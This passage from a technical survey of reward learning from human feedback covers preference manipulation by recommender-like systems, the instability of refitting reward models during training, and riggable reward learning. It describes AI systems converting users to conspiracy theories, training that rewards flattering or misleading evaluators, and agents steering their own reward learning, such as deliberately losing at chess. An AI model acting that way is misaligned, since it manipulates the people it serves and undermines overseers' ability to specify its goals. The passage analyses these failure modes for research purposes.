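| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could have, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Under real-time reward, showing Bob conspiracy theories for n steps earns −100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2). This is positive for three or more steps, so the system converts him. Recommender systems that maximise total clicks resemble this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Final reward favours converting Bob even if there is only one step, because he judges that step after he has been converted. The paper compares this to the usual way of fine-tuning language models, in which people judge a response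 after reading it. Training can then reward a model for flattering or misleading them.

Judging by initial preferences removes the system's direct incentive to change them, which looks safer. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer learns the reward, the system will try to keep him one. Periodically refitting the reward model may not help, because Bob will say he wants more of the same.

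A system that maximizes a person's initial reward can even change the preferences it started from. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would come to dislike that life. A system that maximizes his initial reward encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though by then each further step is worth −10 to him.

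Changing how far ahead the system plans isn't a general solution. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for deterministic problems in which the system can make one irreversible change to a person's preferences. If the average real-time reward per step after the change can be higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change, because any reward lost in making it is lost only once, while the gain continues. Short planning horizons prevent this kind of influence but encourage others. Clickbait, for example, earns a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that considers only the next step will choose it.

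ParetoUD permits only policies that are at least as good as inaction by every standard the person might adopt. Among these, it picks one that can't be improved by one standard without becoming worse by another. For Bob, any conspiracy theory makes things worse by his original standard, so ParetoUD permits only inaction. But a tutor or therapist may need to change people in ways they don't yet value, and this rule could prevent that.

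The examples are small and artificial, but they show that each objective can fail. The paper also assumes that the designer knows every possible θ and how the agent affects it, and that doing nothing is a well-defined option. Choosing among the objectives is hard even with these assumptions, and real designers would also have to estimate these things.

### Earlier, later or reflective preferences

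People sometimes want to bind their future selves, which is one reason to favour their earlier preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and then asks for fast food. Following her earlier instruction protects a goal she chose with this situation in mind. But a system that always did this would deny her the chance to change her mind. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that holding people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change.

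Later preferences may reflect more experience. Alice might learn that her original fears about her health were mistaken. But her assistant might instead have talked her out of well-founded fears because she was easier to satisfy without them. She ends up content in both cases, so we can't tell from her later approval which happened. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* adds that people are more likely to trust a well-aligned system, which gives it more power to shape their values.

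The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a compromise in 2019, in which rational choice follows a weighted combination of a person's past, present and future values. Suppose showing Bob any conspiracy theory is worth −100 by his original values and 100 by his later ones, and doing nothing is worth 0 by both. Showing him the theories is right if his later values have more than half the weight, and wrong if they have less. If the weights depended on how long Bob held each set of values, the system could increase the weight of the later ones by converting him sooner.

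Others would follow the preferences a person would have after careful reflection, or without common reasoning errors. This is a form of privileged reward. It could explain why Bob's conversion is bad and Alice's learning might be good, but someone has to decide what counts as proper reflection. The person may also never reach the cognitive state whose preferences the system is supposed to follow. *Constructive Alignment* raises the related problem that people have preferences at several levels, such as a craving and a wish to be free of it, and it is unclear which level should have authority.

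Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of optimal behaviour will settle these disputes. They point out that people usually help one another acceptably without one, and hope that AI systems can do the same. Their examples support the doubt by showing that a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable. The transition probabilities and reward functions alone therefore don't determine which objective is right.

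More comparisons wouldn't settle the question either, because each answer reflects the evaluator's preferences at the time they are asked. Bob would prefer the trajectory without conspiracy theories if asked before his conversion, and the one with them if asked afterwards. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can also judge changes in preferences. Bob could then say in advance which changes in himself he would accept, although he might judge those changes differently afterwards.

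## What breaks when the reward model changes during training?

Suppose the evaluator's standard stays the same while the learner keeps refitting the reward model and training the policy. Wirth and colleagues note that the learner must then explore both possible utilities and possible policies. Each refit may bring the utility closer to the evaluator's standard, but other parts of the learner still reflect earlier versions of the utility.

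### Value estimates from old rewards

Most reinforcement learning algorithms keep estimates of how much reward will follow a state or an action. After the reward model is refit, these estimates are still based on the old utility.

Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between two actions. The old reward model gave action a 10 and action b 6, and the new one gives a 4 and b 6. After each episode, the agent moves its estimate for the chosen action a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. After n more tries of a, its estimate is

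4 + 6 · 0.9ⁿ,

which falls below 6 at the 11th try. Until then, an agent that picks the highest estimate keeps taking the worse action. If the reward model changes again every ten episodes, the agent may never catch up.

The delay is much longer if the agent's learning rate shrinks over time. An agent that weights all its past rewards equally and has tried an action 1,000 times under the old model needs more than 2,000 further tries before it switches.

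Estimates that are too low cause a different problem. Suppose a third action has an estimate of 2, but the new reward model gives it 9. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate never tries this one, so it never learns the new reward. If it tries the action at random once in 100 episodes, it needs about 900 episodes to raise the estimate above 6.

In longer tasks, many algorithms update the value estimate for each step from the estimate for the next step, so a change to the reward at the end of an episode affects earlier estimates only gradually.

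One remedy is to discard the old value estimates and refit the reward model less often. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) refit a language model's reward model several times during training, each time resetting the value estimates and the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. In an experiment with one random seed, training the policy for longer between refits gave a better final result. They suggest that the new value estimates are inaccurate at first, so with frequent refits the policy spends much of its training on poor estimates.

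### Old labels in stored experience

Off-policy algorithms learn from stored steps, including those that earlier policies took. Each step is normally stored with the reward it received at the time, so the replay buffer can contain rewards from many versions of the reward model.

Mixing labels from different versions of the reward model can reverse a ranking that every version shares. Suppose the old version scores action a at 5 and action b at 4, and the new one scores them at 1 and 0, so a is ahead by 1 point in both. If every stored example of b was labeled before the refit and every example of a after it, b has a label of 4 and a has a label of 1, so the agent learns to choose b.

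On-policy algorithms avoid this problem by learning only from the current policy's recent experience. Christiano and colleagues chose such algorithms in 2017 because they cope better with changing rewards, but discarding old experience means that the agent has to collect much more of it. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, keep the old experience and replace its labels:

1. The agent explores without a task reward and stores what happens.
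2. An evaluator compares pairs of short clips, and the learner fits a reward model to all the answers so far.
3. The learner uses this model to recompute the reward of every stored step.
4. The agent collects more experience, labels it with the same model and trains on random samples from the whole store.
5. After a set number of training rounds, the process returns to step 2.

In the example, relabelling assigns 1 to a and 0 to b, so the agent chooses a again. Its value estimates are out of date immediately after relabelling, but it can correct them from stored experience without repeating those actions.

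Lee and colleagues tested the method on three simulated walking and running tasks and six robot-arm tasks, using a program to compare clips by their true reward. With 1,400 comparisons on each walking or running task, their agent matched one trained directly on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with more comparisons. These results reflect several changes combined, but in a separate test on a four-legged robot, relabelling alone significantly improved performance.

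Relabelling requires the store to contain every input to the reward model. If the reward depends on history, the learner must therefore store whole trajectories or recompute the memory for each step. If the memory is a learned vector, refitting can also change what its numbers represent, so a policy that uses the vector has to adapt to the new representation.

### Shifts that comparisons leave open

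Comparisons of equal-length clips can't detect a constant added to every step's score, so refitting the reward model can change the optimal policy without changing any predicted comparison result. For example, if the refit adds 0.1 per step, two 25-step clips both gain 2.5, and the difference between their scores stays the same.

Whole episodes can have different lengths. A 100-step episode gains 10 and a 10-step episode gains 1, so the shift favours the longer episode by 9. Suppose an agent can finish a task in 10 steps or wander around for 100:

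| Shift per step | Finish in 10 steps | Wander for 100 steps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | Finish |
| +0.1 | 9 | 12 | Wander |
| −0.1 | 7 | −8 | Finish |

All three utilities fit the comparisons equally well. If successive refits select different utilities, the agent may alternate between finishing and wandering, even though the evaluator has provided no new information.

Normalisation can stop this movement. After each refit, the learner scores a fixed set of steps, calculates the mean and standard deviation of those scores, and then replaces every score u with

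(u − mean) / standard deviation.

A shift of 0.1 raises both u and the mean by 0.1, so subtracting the mean cancels it. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes changes in scale, which would otherwise alter the effect of a KL penalty.

But normalisation makes the constant consistent without making it correct. If every step in the reference set should carry a 1-point penalty, subtracting the mean removes the penalty, and the agent gains nothing by finishing sooner. Evidence about the right constant has to come from the remedies described earlier, such as comparing clips of different lengths.

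The reference set also has to stay fixed. Suppose the learner subtracts the average score of the current policy's latest steps from each step's score, and this average rises from 1 to 3 as the policy improves. A step that scores 2 then changes from +1 to −1 after the subtraction. If the agent can end the episode early, it may do so to avoid steps that it used to seek out.

Language-model training often normalises scores within a group of responses to the same prompt. The advantage of response i is

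Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is its score, and μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, show that replacing every score r with br + d, where b > 0, leaves these advantages unchanged. A refit that shifts all the responses to a prompt equally therefore has no effect. A shift of 0.1 per step would not cancel in a group of episodes with different lengths, because it wouldn't change all the totals equally.

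Normalising rewards within groups can also magnify small errors. If two responses score 0 and 0.01, their advantages are −1 and 1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 10. If refitting the reward model reverses this small difference, training then favours the other response just as strongly.

### Rewards from moving comparisons

The reward for a response can change during training even if the reward model stays fixed. This happens when the reward depends on how the response compares with other responses, and those other responses change.

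*RRC* uses language models that read two responses and write a judgement about which is better. These models are good at ranking responses, but training often uses them to produce a numerical score, such as the probability they assign to one response being better. *RRC* instead gives a response a reward of 0.1 for each win. In one method, the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and the model compares each with the others. In another, the model compares each response with eight anchors, which are responses from a fixed reference policy.

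Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that taking the anchors from the current policy would create a moving target, because the anchors would improve along with the policy. Fixed anchors avoid this. With improving anchors, a response that beat six of the eight early in training would earn 0.6, but the same response would earn 0.2 later if it beat only two.

The harm from changing the comparison set during training depends on how the rewards shift. Group normalisation cancels a loss of reward that is the same for every response to a prompt, but it doesn't cancel changes in the gaps between responses. When responses compete only with one another, their average reward also doesn't measure progress. Without ties, eight responses always share 28 wins, so their average reward is always 0.35. Rewards against fixed anchors do measure progress, but once every response beats all eight anchors, they all earn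 0.8 and training can no longer distinguish between them.

The paper reports how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. These results are for policies that reason before they answer:

| Size of reward model | Predicted probability as reward | Wins against the group | Wins against fixed anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 31.4% | 36.4% | 35.8% |
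| 8 billion parameters | 35.8% | 38.7% | 39.4% |

Counting wins helped in both cases, but neither way of choosing opponents was consistently better here. On Arena-Hard v2, a harder benchmark, fixed anchors did better with both reward models (9.8% against 8.8%, and 11.0% against 9.0%). These results are only indirect evidence about moving targets, because the two methods differ in more than whether their opponents change. The anchor method also never compares the sampled responses with one another.

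### Comparisons that no longer match the policy

A reward model can also become less accurate because the policy changes. In the usual procedure for language models, the initial model writes the responses that people compare. Training then makes the policy's responses less and less like those responses. The section on small errors described the resulting overoptimisation when the reward model stays fixed.

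Ackermann and colleagues argue that more comparisons from the initial policy may not solve this problem. They assume the reward model is misspecified, meaning no setting of its parameters reproduces the human reward exactly. With unlimited comparisons, the learner finds the parameters that best fit the initial policy's responses, but these generally differ from the ones that best fit the current policy's responses. The learner therefore estimates the wrong direction for improving the policy, and may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited data and training.

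Suppose an evaluator prefers longer answers up to 10 sentences and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only multiply the length by a weight w. For simplicity, the evaluator compares only two kinds of pair. In 98% of comparisons, the answers have 4 and 6 sentences, and the evaluator prefers 6. In the other 2%, they have 14 and 16, and the evaluator prefers 14. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives

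2w = log(0.98 / 0.02), or w ≈ 1.95.

An agent trained on this utility writes ever longer answers. More data in the same proportions gives the same w.

The argument depends on the reward model being misspecified. A model that could represent the peak at 10 sentences could fit both kinds of pair, and with enough data about each, it would be accurate for both policies. Even the best parameters for the current policy may only approximate the human reward, so switching to them doesn't guarantee the best policy under that reward.

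The most direct remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses, but this takes evaluators' time. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the existing comparisons. The importance weight of a pair of responses a and a′ to prompt x is

[π(a | x) · π(a′ | x)] / [π₁(a | x) · π₁(a′ | x)],

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the initial one. This is how many times as likely the current policy is to produce the pair. Multiplying each comparison's loss by its weight makes the expected loss equal to what it would be on the current policy's responses.

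In the example, suppose the current policy would produce the short pair 10% of the time and the long pair 90% of the time. The short pair's weight is 0.10/0.98, or about 0.1, and the long pair's is 0.90/0.02 = 45. The weighted fit gives

2w = log(0.10 / 0.90), or w ≈ −1.10.

Without any new comparisons, the reward model now gives shorter answers higher scores, matching the evaluator's preference at these lengths. But if there are 1,000 comparisons, only 20 carry 90% of the weight, and the effective sample size is only about 25 equally weighted comparisons.

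The paper proves that the weighted method approaches the best available fit as the number of comparisons grows, provided the weights and losses are bounded. The error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight and, for typical models, inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. With a largest weight of 45, the same guarantee could therefore require about 2,000 times as many comparisons as without reweighting.

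### Repeated rounds on the same comparisons

An exact correction would require a new reward model after every policy update. Ackermann and colleagues use an approximation:

1. Fit a reward model to the comparisons and train the policy on 100,000 samples.
2. Calculate the importance weights for the new policy and refit the reward model.
3. Reset the value estimates and make the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty.
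4. Train the policy on another 100,000 samples, and repeat from step 2 if needed.

They tested this on summarising posts and on a chatbot task. A reward model with 8 billion parameters replaced the human evaluator, both for labelling comparisons and for judging the results. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. "Two rounds" means the original reward model and one refit.

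| Task and model | One fixed reward model | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The second round helped in every case, and the third helped in all but one, though usually by less than the second. The first row averages three random seeds, and the others use one each. When a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, did the labelling and judging instead, the summaries scored 57.0%, 62.9% and 70.4%.

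Importance weighting may explain only part of these gains. To keep the weights from varying too much, the method raises them to the power 0.001. A pair that the current policy is 1,000 times as likely to produce would get less than 1% more weight. The ratios for long responses can be far more extreme, so the weights are not all equal, but they are still far from the exact correction in the theorem.

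An experiment with one random seed tested some of the changes separately. Standard training scored 59.6%, and the full method with three rounds scored 71.7%. Moving the KL reference without refitting the reward model scored 67.5%, which accounted for 7.9 points of the full method's 12.1-point gain. Resetting the value estimates alone scored 60.0%, but that test kept the reward model fixed, so it doesn't measure the benefit of discarding estimates after the reward has changed.

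The KL formula from earlier shows why moving the reference has such a large effect. If each round finds its exact optimum, it multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r/λ) and rescales them to add up to 1. After m rounds with the same utility r, the policy is

π(a | x) = π₁(a | x) · exp(m · r(x, a)/λ) / Z(x).

A single round with a penalty of λ/m would give the same policy. Moving the reference therefore weakens the penalty, even though λ doesn't change. Ackermann and colleagues also tried weakening the penalty in standard training, which improved the result but still fell short of their full method.

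### When the policy selects its own evidence

Fresh comparisons match the current policy, but they let the policy affect its own future reward. In the earlier fit of the errand example, AB ranked first because it appeared in three times as many comparisons as BA. If the agent then produces more AB and the ratio rises to nine, AB's lead over AA and BB doubles from about 1.10 to 2.20. The final utility therefore depends on which trajectory the agent happened to favour at the start.

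In other cases, the agent ends up with a worse policy. Suppose three options are worth 10, 5 and 0, but the first comparisons omit the best one and the reward model values it at 2. The agent chooses the option worth 5, so the evaluator never sees the best one and the underestimate goes uncorrected. If the reward model had instead rated the worst option highest, the agent would have chosen it and the evaluator's answers would have exposed the mistake. New comparisons therefore correct overestimates more readily than underestimates.

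More varied behaviour makes this less likely. Before the first comparison, Lee and colleagues reward the agent for reaching states far from those it has already visited. On the four-legged robot, adding this to relabelling improved performance further. The learner can also choose pairs for which several reward models give different predictions, or for which the predicted probability is close to 50%. Both rules did better than random selection on the four-legged robot, but made no difference on two simpler tasks. Neither rule helps if the best behaviour never appears in the recorded clips.

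Fresh comparisons also need an evaluator who adds information. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, train the reward model and the policy together without one. After initial training on ordinary preference data, their reward model learns from labels it generates itself:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. A separate output of the reward model predicts the average score for that prompt. Responses above this prediction count as good and those below it as bad, and the method discards responses that are too close to call.
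3. Training pushes the scores of good responses above the prediction and those of bad ones below it. The method then updates the prediction.
4. The policy trains on the new scores, and the process repeats with its next responses.

This process can reinforce the reward model's mistakes. If a bad response scores 3 when the predicted score is 1, it counts as good, and the update may raise its score further. The paper argues that training the policy tends to produce responses that the reward model scores wrongly, and that these are useful training examples. But the loss in this argument also uses the reward model's labels, so reducing this loss doesn't guarantee closer agreement with people.

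Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose only slightly, from 76.0% to 76.7% with one policy model and 77.3% with another. With a frozen policy, the averages were 76.4% and 76.5%. When the method used each group's actual mean score instead of the learned prediction, accuracy fell to about 69%, so the result depends heavily on how the method turns scores into labels.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

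An agent that expects its actions to affect the reward it learns may have a reason to steer the learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns a reward function while maximising it, and that knows how its learning process works. The process assigns probabilities to reward functions R after each complete history h of actions and observations.

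The process is uninfluenceable if learning the reward means finding out about a world that already determines it. Let μ be the environment the agent is in. There must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

P(R | h) = sum over all μ of P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about μ, but not which reward belongs to each μ.

Unriggability is a weaker condition than uninfluenceability, because every uninfluenceable process is unriggable but some unriggable processes can be influenced. It requires the expected learned reward function to be the same for every policy, from any point in the episode onwards, so the agent can't make one reward function more likely on average.

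In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as their goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so the banker goal yields a reward of 10, while the doctor goal yields 1.

| How the parents would answer | What the child's choice of parent affects | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with banker and doctor equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
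| Each answer is independent, with banker and doctor equally likely | The goal if the parents disagree, but not the overall odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | The goal, with certainty | Riggable |

In the last case, a child who maximises reward asks the mother, even if asking her makes things worse under both goals. Suppose asking her loses the child 2 points whichever career is right. The child gets 10 − 2 = 8 by asking her and becoming a banker, but only 1 by asking the father and becoming a doctor. Under either fixed goal, the child would do 2 points better by asking the father.

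An unriggable process can also go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this rule so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. A white win and a black win are still equally likely to be the rewarded outcome, so the process is unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is easier than winning one, so the agent reverses the rule.

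Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, an unriggable process has the same expected reward as some uninfluenceable one. They also present a counterfactual method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In the parents example, a simple solution is to decide beforehand that the father's answer always counts. The child can still ask the mother for clues about what he would say, but can't change the goal by asking her.

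The errand loop is riggable by this definition, because the policy affects the expected utility that the learner ends up with. This can happen without the agent intending it. Most preference-based methods train the policy as if the current utility were permanent, so the agent has no incentive to plan for the next refit. It would have that incentive if it maximised reward across several refits.

### A utility that works for only one policy

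A reward model that changes during training can guide one policy successfully and still fail to train another, because each version only has to help the current policy improve. No single version needs to represent the whole task.

Suppose early comparisons teach a robot to stand up, and later ones concern how fast it walks. If the learner discards the early comparisons, the final reward model may correctly predict every choice between upright robots and still give a high score to one that slides along the floor. The original robot already stands, so it may never try sliding. A new robot trained on the final model starts from random movements and might learn to slide. Importance weighting carries a similar risk because it improves the model's fit near the current policy but worsens it for behaviour the policy no longer produces.

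Keeping some early comparisons in the data reduces this risk. Training a new policy on the learned utility, as described earlier, can reveal it. *The Flip Side of RLHF* includes such a test. The table gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

| Policy model | Original reward model, kept fixed | Reward model and policy updated together | New policy trained on the finished reward model |
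|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.31% | 17.85% | 20.20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.68% | 53.28% | 54.24% |

The finished reward models worked for training new policies. The adjusted results were better than those from joint training, possibly because the new policies never trained on the less accurate early versions of the reward models. A language model judged the answers, so the test might miss errors that the judge shares with the reward model. The new policies also began as trained language models, which makes this an easier test than training a robot that starts with random movements.

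### When the policy reaches the right limit

If the reward model eventually settles down, the policy can end up optimal for the final utility. Let Uₖ be the utility after the k-th refit and U its limit. Suppose Uₖ is within εₖ of U on every trajectory, and the current policy's expected utility is ηₖ below the maximum under Uₖ. By the argument used earlier for a limit on every error, with U in place of the true reward, the policy's expected utility under U is at most

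2εₖ + ηₖ

below the maximum. If εₖ and ηₖ both shrink to zero, the policy's expected utility approaches the maximum under U. If there are finitely many candidate policies and every suboptimal one is at least g below the maximum, the agent has an optimal policy as soon as 2εₖ + ηₖ is less than g.

Stable predictions aren't enough to make εₖ shrink. If the reward's per-step offset alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 across refits, the predicted preferences between clips of equal length stay the same, but the utility of a 100-step episode changes by 20 with each refit. A small average error isn't enough either, as the earlier example of the rare trajectory showed.

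For ηₖ to shrink, the policy has to learn faster than the reward model changes. If a refit changes the utility of each trajectory by at most δₖ, it can add up to 2δₖ to the policy's shortfall. Suppose the training between refits always halves the shortfall. Then

ηₖ₊₁ ≤ ½(ηₖ + 2δₖ).

If δₖ shrinks to zero, so does ηₖ. If δₖ stays at 0.1, this bound settles at 0.2. Refitting less often gives the policy more time to reduce its shortfall, but also trains it for longer on each outdated utility. The halving assumption can also fail, because a policy that has stopped exploring, or whose learning rate has fallen almost to zero, may never adapt to the new utility.

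With a KL penalty, the same argument applies to the penalised objective as long as the reference policy and the penalty weight λ stay fixed. If the reference keeps moving to the latest policy, the penalty's effect fades, and the policy approaches the best responses the initial policy could produce.

The policy can satisfy all these conditions and still be poor by the evaluator's standard. In the example with options worth 10, 5 and 0, the reward model may stop changing while it still gives the option worth 10 a score of 2. The agent then chooses the option worth 5, which is optimal under the final reward model.
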